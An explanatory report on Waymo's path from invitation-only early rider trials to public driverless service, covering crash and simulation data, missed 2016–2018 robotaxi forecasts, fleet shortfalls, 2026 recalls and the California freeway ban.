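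In autumn 2019, Waymo emailed early riders that a van might soon arrive with nobody in front, 9to5Google reported. This time no employee had to ride along. Insurance Journal (2019) wrote that Waymo had been expanding these "rider only" trips since late summer for a few hundred people. It added that these riders did not always have to pay at first, but by December were paying rates competitive with Uber's and Lyft's.

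By early 2020, Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and 5 to 10 percent of them were driverless, according to Webb and colleagues. That is 50 to 200 driverless rides a week, or less than one for each of the few hundred people who had access to them.

By the same numbers, the average user took only three to six rides a month in early 2020, if Waymo still had about 1,500 monthly users then. Most users must have made most of their trips some other way, so the families who had largely given up driving were probably exceptions.

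Waymo (2020) confirmed that the early riders who took driverless trips before the public opening were under non-disclosure agreements. Waymo One customers had been free to talk about their rides since December 2018, but their vans had safety drivers. The agreements therefore limited independent accounts of driverless trips, which would have been the most useful ones. There were exceptions, such as JJ Ricks, whom Waymo released from his agreement in 2020.

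### The public opening

On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened its driverless service to Waymo One customers, who could bring friends and family and share whatever they liked. It planned to let new customers join directly through the app over the following weeks. For the time being, every ride would be driverless.

The jump from at most 10 percent to 100 percent was partly due to the pandemic, so it overstates how much the technology had improved. Waymo was resuming service and wanted to install barriers between the front and back seats before safety drivers shared vans with passengers again. When the drivers returned, they would add capacity and cover a larger area. At the opening, driverless rides were available in only about half of the 100-square-mile service area, according to Futurism.

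A remote team could give a driverless van information or directions when it got stuck, for example at an intersection where the traffic lights had failed. Webb and colleagues stressed that these employees did not drive the vans by remote control. The van still did all the steering and braking, so a remote employee could not be relied on to prevent a crash that was a second away.

### Crashes and simulated crashes

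The paper by Schwall and colleagues gave outsiders their first detailed look at how safely the vans drove around Phoenix. It covers 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in 2019 and the 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. All of these miles were on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the driverless vans did not run in heavy rain or dust storms.

Safety drivers prevented some crashes, so Schwall and colleagues also simulated what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did for its California reports:

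1. They gave the van's software the sensor recordings from the takeover and calculated where it would have driven.
2. They checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved, and checked again for contact.

The last step matters because other people react to what the van does. For example, a van might start to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and the safety driver might take over and keep going. In the first simulation, the van slows down and the car behind appears to hit it, but that car's driver would probably have slowed too.

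The researchers counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. They did not expect severe or life-threatening injuries from any of them. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated. The worst was a simulated crash with a car that turned left across the van's path. Other road users had broken a rule or made a mistake in nearly every case, including all eight serious ones. The vans never hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or a fixed object, even in simulation.

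In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle hit the van from behind. The hesitant driving that riders described may have contributed to these collisions, four of which happened while a van was waiting to turn right. But real crashes during supervised driving tend to be rear-end ones anyway, because safety drivers can prevent most other kinds more easily. When the simulated contacts are included, rear-end collisions make up 34 percent of the total, the same as their share of police-reported crashes on similar roads. This weakens the case that hesitant driving contributed but doesn't rule it out, because a share of crashes doesn't show how often they happen.

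The paper also allows a rough estimate of how often safety drivers took over in Phoenix, a figure Waymo had never published. In 27 takeovers, a contact occurred only in simulation. These were less than 0.1 percent of all takeovers, so there must have been more than 27,000 in total, or at least one every 226 miles on average. This rate is not comparable with Waymo's California figures, which leave out routine takeovers.

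The simulations are the weakest part of the evidence. They rest on Waymo's own models of human behavior, which assume a single response in each situation even though real drivers differ in how quickly they react. Schwall and colleagues called such simulations informative but not definitive. Still, by publishing every minor contact, along with simulated crashes, Waymo was far more open than it had been during the early rider program.

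The driverless vans had covered only 65,000 miles, or about five years of driving for an average American, based on the paper's comparison of 6.1 million miles to over 500 years. They had one crash, in September 2020, when another car hit a slowing van from behind. The rate of contacts in the whole dataset implies about half a crash over that distance, so one is unremarkable. The data can't show whether the vans were less likely than human drivers to kill someone, because Americans drive roughly 90 million miles per road death, about fifteen times the distance in the study. Waymo's decision to open the service therefore relied much more on supervised driving, simulation and engineering tests than on experience with driverless rides.

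### Invitation-only trials after 2020

Waymo went back to invitation-only trials when it entered new areas, such as San Francisco in 2021, where riders again had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2022, it announced another such trial for downtown Phoenix. Employees would ride first, with specialists behind the wheel, and members of the public would follow through its Trusted Tester program, 9to5Google reported. Waymo (2024) still used the old name in its review of that year, thanking its "early riders in Austin", where Steve Mahan had ridden alone in 2015.

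## Robotaxi forecasts of 2015 to 2018 and what happened by 2026

Between 2016 and 2018, executives and analysts forecast large driverless fleets for 2019, 2021 or 2022. Much of the car industry was already behind its own schedule by October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix suburbs. Nearly every forecast with a date failed, and some will probably be wrong by more than a decade.

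Many forecasters failed to distinguish three achievements that turned out to be years apart. The easiest was a single driverless ride, which Google gave Steve Mahan in 2015. A driverless service open to any resident of one area took five more years. Robotaxis are still far from providing a substantial share of travel in the United States. The forecasts of 2016 and 2017 often read as if, once a car could complete a trip by itself, the rest was mainly a matter of building more cars.

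### The forecasts

The ride-hailing company Lyft made some of the boldest forecasts. In September 2016, its co-founder John Zimmer predicted in *Lyft Co-Founder* that self-driving fleets would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. A Lyft presentation by Emily Castor promised one billion electric self-driving rides a year by 2025. In November 2026, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That is about 26 million a year, or less than 3 percent of Lyft's figure.

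Ford announced in August 2016 that a Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals would be in commercial ride service "in high volumes" in 2021, according to the press release in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016).

General Motors (GM) set an even earlier date. Its president, Dan Ammann, told investors in November 2017 that "if we continue on the current rate of change" the company would be ready in 2019 to deploy at large scale in the most complex environments, SupplyChainBrain reported. Auto Service World's *GM eyes 2019 for autonomous vehicles* added that the cars would have no human backup driver. GM was extrapolating from about 18 months of rapid improvement. Such extrapolation is risky because progress can slow, as it did at Waymo, whose takeover rate improved fourfold in 2016 but barely improved in 2017.

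In his best-known forecast from these years, Elon Musk said in October 2016 that Tesla expected one of its cars to be able to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fehrenbacher, 2016). The driver would not need to touch anything, even to recharge the battery, according to Teslarati. Musk repeated the goal in a TED talk the next spring, as BGR's *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself* recounts. Tesla missed the deadline, even though it could have picked the route and the day.

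In May 2017, a few weeks after the Phoenix program opened, the think tank RethinkX predicted in *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95 percent of US passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. Safe Home Alabama's *Why 95 Percent of Your Driving Won't Be in Your Own Car* presented the Phoenix trial as the start of this shift.

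The trial also drew confident reactions from people with no product to sell. In a blog post about the launch, Shedlock (2017) wrote that anyone who expected Google, Ford, GM, Tesla and several other companies all to fail needed "a serious reality check". Shedlock was right, but the claim required only one of those companies to succeed. Shedlock's favorite reader comment predicted that self-driving cars would work, that they would be hugely popular and that no skeptic would admit to having been wrong. The reader gave no dates, so it is hard to say when the prediction could have been proved wrong.

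Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT professor, was one of the skeptics. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions, including that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area.

| Who | When | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | August 2016 | A Level 4 car without a steering wheel, in ride service in high volumes | 2021 | Missed. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. |
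| Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| RethinkX | May 2017 | Self-driving electric fleets provide 95 percent of US passenger miles | 2030 | Not yet due, but almost certain to fail |
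| Waymo | November 2017 | A driverless ride service for the public around Phoenix, in an area that grows to about 600 square miles | None | The service opened in October 2020. The area was over 350 square miles in 2026. |
| Ammann, GM | November 2017 | Ready for large-scale driverless service in the most complex environments | 2019 | Missed. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. |
| Brooks | January 2018 | No driverless taxis with arbitrary stops in a major US city | Before 2032 | Too pessimistic. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. |
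| Waymo and Jaguar | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, for a potential one million trips a day | About 2022 | Missed. Waymo's whole fleet gave about 71,000 rides a day in late 2026. |

On an ordinary reading, Brooks's prediction was too pessimistic by about eight years, though he could object that Waymo's cars still stop only where it is legal and sometimes leave riders with a short walk. The table probably makes the industry look worse than a fair sample of opinion from 2017 would, because people remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones.

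Waymo's forecast of November 2017 did better than most because it concerned a single metropolitan area and gave no date. Korosec reported that the driverless zone would "eventually" cover about 600 square miles. Waymo did worse when it named a year. In its Jaguar announcement of March 2018, it promised a self-driving service for the public later that year, but the service that opened that December still had safety drivers.

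### Waymo's vehicle orders of 2018

Waymo announced two large vehicle deals in the spring of 2018. In March, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said it would build up to 20,000 electric I-PACE cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, enough for "a potential one million trips per day". In May, FCA US (2018), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, said it would supply up to 62,000 more Pacifica minivans. It had delivered only 600 by then, and Waymo did not say when the 62,000 would arrive, according to Fortune (2018).

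Waymo's forecast of a million trips a day had no firm date either. Route Fifty (2018) read it as a forecast for 2020, but noted that readers could quibble with Waymo's math. An Associated Press report in The Columbian said Jaguar would deliver the cars from 2020 to 2022, so the end of 2022 is a fairer deadline.

Waymo ended up with about 3,500 Jaguars, or about 18 percent of the 20,000. In May 2025 it had over 1,500 vehicles in service, had received its last delivery from Jaguar and planned to fit out over 2,000 more, according to Waymo (2025). The deal was for "up to 20,000" cars, which allows for 3,500, but few readers in 2018 would have taken it that way. The best figure for the whole fleet comes from a recall in June 2026, which covered 3,871 robotaxis, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). The two deals of 2018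 would have supplied up to 82,000 vehicles, about 21 times as many.

The shortfall in trips is even larger than the shortfall in Jaguars. Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or one fourteenth of the million. Part of the gap comes from the number of cars and part from how much each car does:

- **Cars:** 20,000 is 5.2 times 3,871.
- **Trips per car:** a million trips from 20,000 cars is 50 per car per day. Waymo's 71,000 rides from 3,871 cars is about 18, so the forecast was 2.7 times too high.

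The two factors multiply to give the full fourteenfold gap. Not all 3,871 cars were necessarily carrying passengers, so 18 trips per car per day may be a little low. S&P Global's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028* gives over 400,000 rides a week from about 2,500 vehicles at an earlier date, or about 23 per car per day. An all-day average of 50 was never realistic, because it would require a new trip every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time for charging, cleaning or the empty drive to the next passenger. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, did call the million trips theoretical, according to The Robot Report.

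### Why it took longer

The cars could handle most ordinary driving by 2017. Much of the remaining work concerned situations that are rare for any one car but frequent for a large fleet. Suppose a car meets a confusing road closure once every million miles. A fleet of 100 minivans that each drive 50 miles a day would meet one every 200 days. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would meet one about every three days. A trial the size of the early rider program might therefore never reveal a problem that a larger fleet meets regularly.

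Waymo's stored maps can miss temporary closures, such as those for freeway construction. In 2026 several robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, which led to Waymo's June recall, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and began to bring them back in late July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. In November, three of its cars entered another construction closure.

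Ammann told investors that safety would be "the deciding factor" in when GM removed the driver, according to *GM Plans to Debut Self-Driving Cars for Ride-Sharing in 2019* (Vanian, 2017). This was hard to reconcile with a 2019 deadline, because proving safety takes a great deal of driving. American drivers average one death per 90 million miles. If a robotaxi had the same death rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*n*/90 million), which falls to 5 percent at about 270 million miles. A company would thus need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show from its record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars were less deadly than human drivers. Waymo's first 100 minivans would have needed 148 years to drive that far at 50 miles a day each.

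Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be measured sooner. Waymo says its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that these totals are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing, so many of the miles were driven with older software. That is a fair objection to the exact percentages, but the newest data also look good. In California, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in seven quarters, counting any contact, however minor.

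Cost was another obstacle. At the list price of about $70,000, the 20,000 Jaguars would have cost $1.4 billion before Waymo added any sensors or computers. As long as each car had a safety driver, Waymo also had to pay a person for every hour of service, as a taxi company does. Buying tens of thousands of cars before they could run without a safety driver would have made little sense, which is probably the main reason Waymo never completed the big orders of 2018.

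Driverless cars have running costs of their own. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles.

Regulation explains only part of the early delay. Arizona's rules already allowed driverless cars in 2018, but Waymo did not open its driverless service there until October 2020. Rules have mattered more for the later expansion. California did not approve Waymo's plan to expand across 18 counties until August 2026. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026 but still had no permit by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026).

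Three of Waymo's largest rivals had given up by the end of 2022. Uber had planned to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for its self-driving fleet, but it sold its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020, less than three years after the fatal crash in Tempe. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022.

GM's Cruise got furthest, with paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the person and dragged them about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. These companies left mostly because the delay meant years of further spending before they could expect a profit. Their exits also removed most of the fleets that forecasters in 2016 and 2017 had counted on.

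### Robotaxis in late 2026

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 in the same week. The higher number fits the list of openings better, because *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September, and Las Vegas followed two weeks later.

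Most of the cars are in a few places. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 robotaxis in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. Several newer areas had 100 or fewer. The Phoenix service area covers more than 900 square kilometers (about 350 square miles), over three times the size of the zone the early riders used.

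On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, so its passengers are currently limited to ordinary streets. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it did not say how long the pause would last (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

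The ban limits the service but doesn't threaten its existence. After the pause in May, California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to a record of about 357,000 a week in September. But the department found that cars had kept entering construction zones after Waymo took corrective measures in the spring, so regulators have good reason to ask for more evidence this time.

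Tesla is now one of Waymo's main American competitors. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service across five markets, about as much as Tesla's entire robotaxi zone in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Amazon's Zoox began carrying the public in Las Vegas in 2025. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025, close to Waymo's total at the time.

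Uber returned to the business as a partner of other companies. In September 2026 it opened London's first robotaxi service with the British company Wayve, although a driver still sits ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Waymo hopes to open in Tokyo in 2027 (Herger, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, 2026). It also plans a service in Germany, beginning with mapping streets and testing with drivers (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

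### Growth since 2024

Optimists can reply that robotaxis did arrive, though later than the forecasters of 2017 predicted. Waymo gave at most 2,000 rides a week in early 2020, few of them driverless. It reported 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and more than five times as many by November 2026, so its weekly rides have doubled about once a year. The missed deadlines of 2019 to 2022 were therefore poor evidence that robotaxis would never work.

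At that pace, Waymo would reach a million rides a day in the second half of 2030, about eight years late. But growth in California, its largest market, has slowed. Rides there were 50 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and third-quarter rides were 3 percent below the second quarter's. If the entire service grew by 50 percent a year, Waymo would reach a million rides a day in 2033.

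Even at the faster pace, robotaxis would fall far short of RethinkX's forecast. If its average trip is 4.25 miles, as in California, Waymo carries passengers about 110 million miles a year, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion. To provide 95 percent of that by the end of 2030, robotaxi travel would have to double roughly every three months for four years. Tesla and Zoox provide too few rides to change this much.

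How fast Waymo grows may again depend on how many vehicles it can get. Jaguar no longer makes the I-PACE, and Waymo has begun to add the Ojai, a van meant to be cheaper. About 300 were in service in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Waymo has also raised $16 billion, and S&P Global reported a plan for Hyundai to supply 50,000 cars by 2028. At 18 rides a day each, those cars would provide 900,000 rides a day, close to the 2018 forecast. Waymo is much better prepared to use them than it was in 2018, because it already runs thousands of cars without drivers. However, most of the 62,000 minivans that Fiat Chrysler announced in 2018 never arrived.
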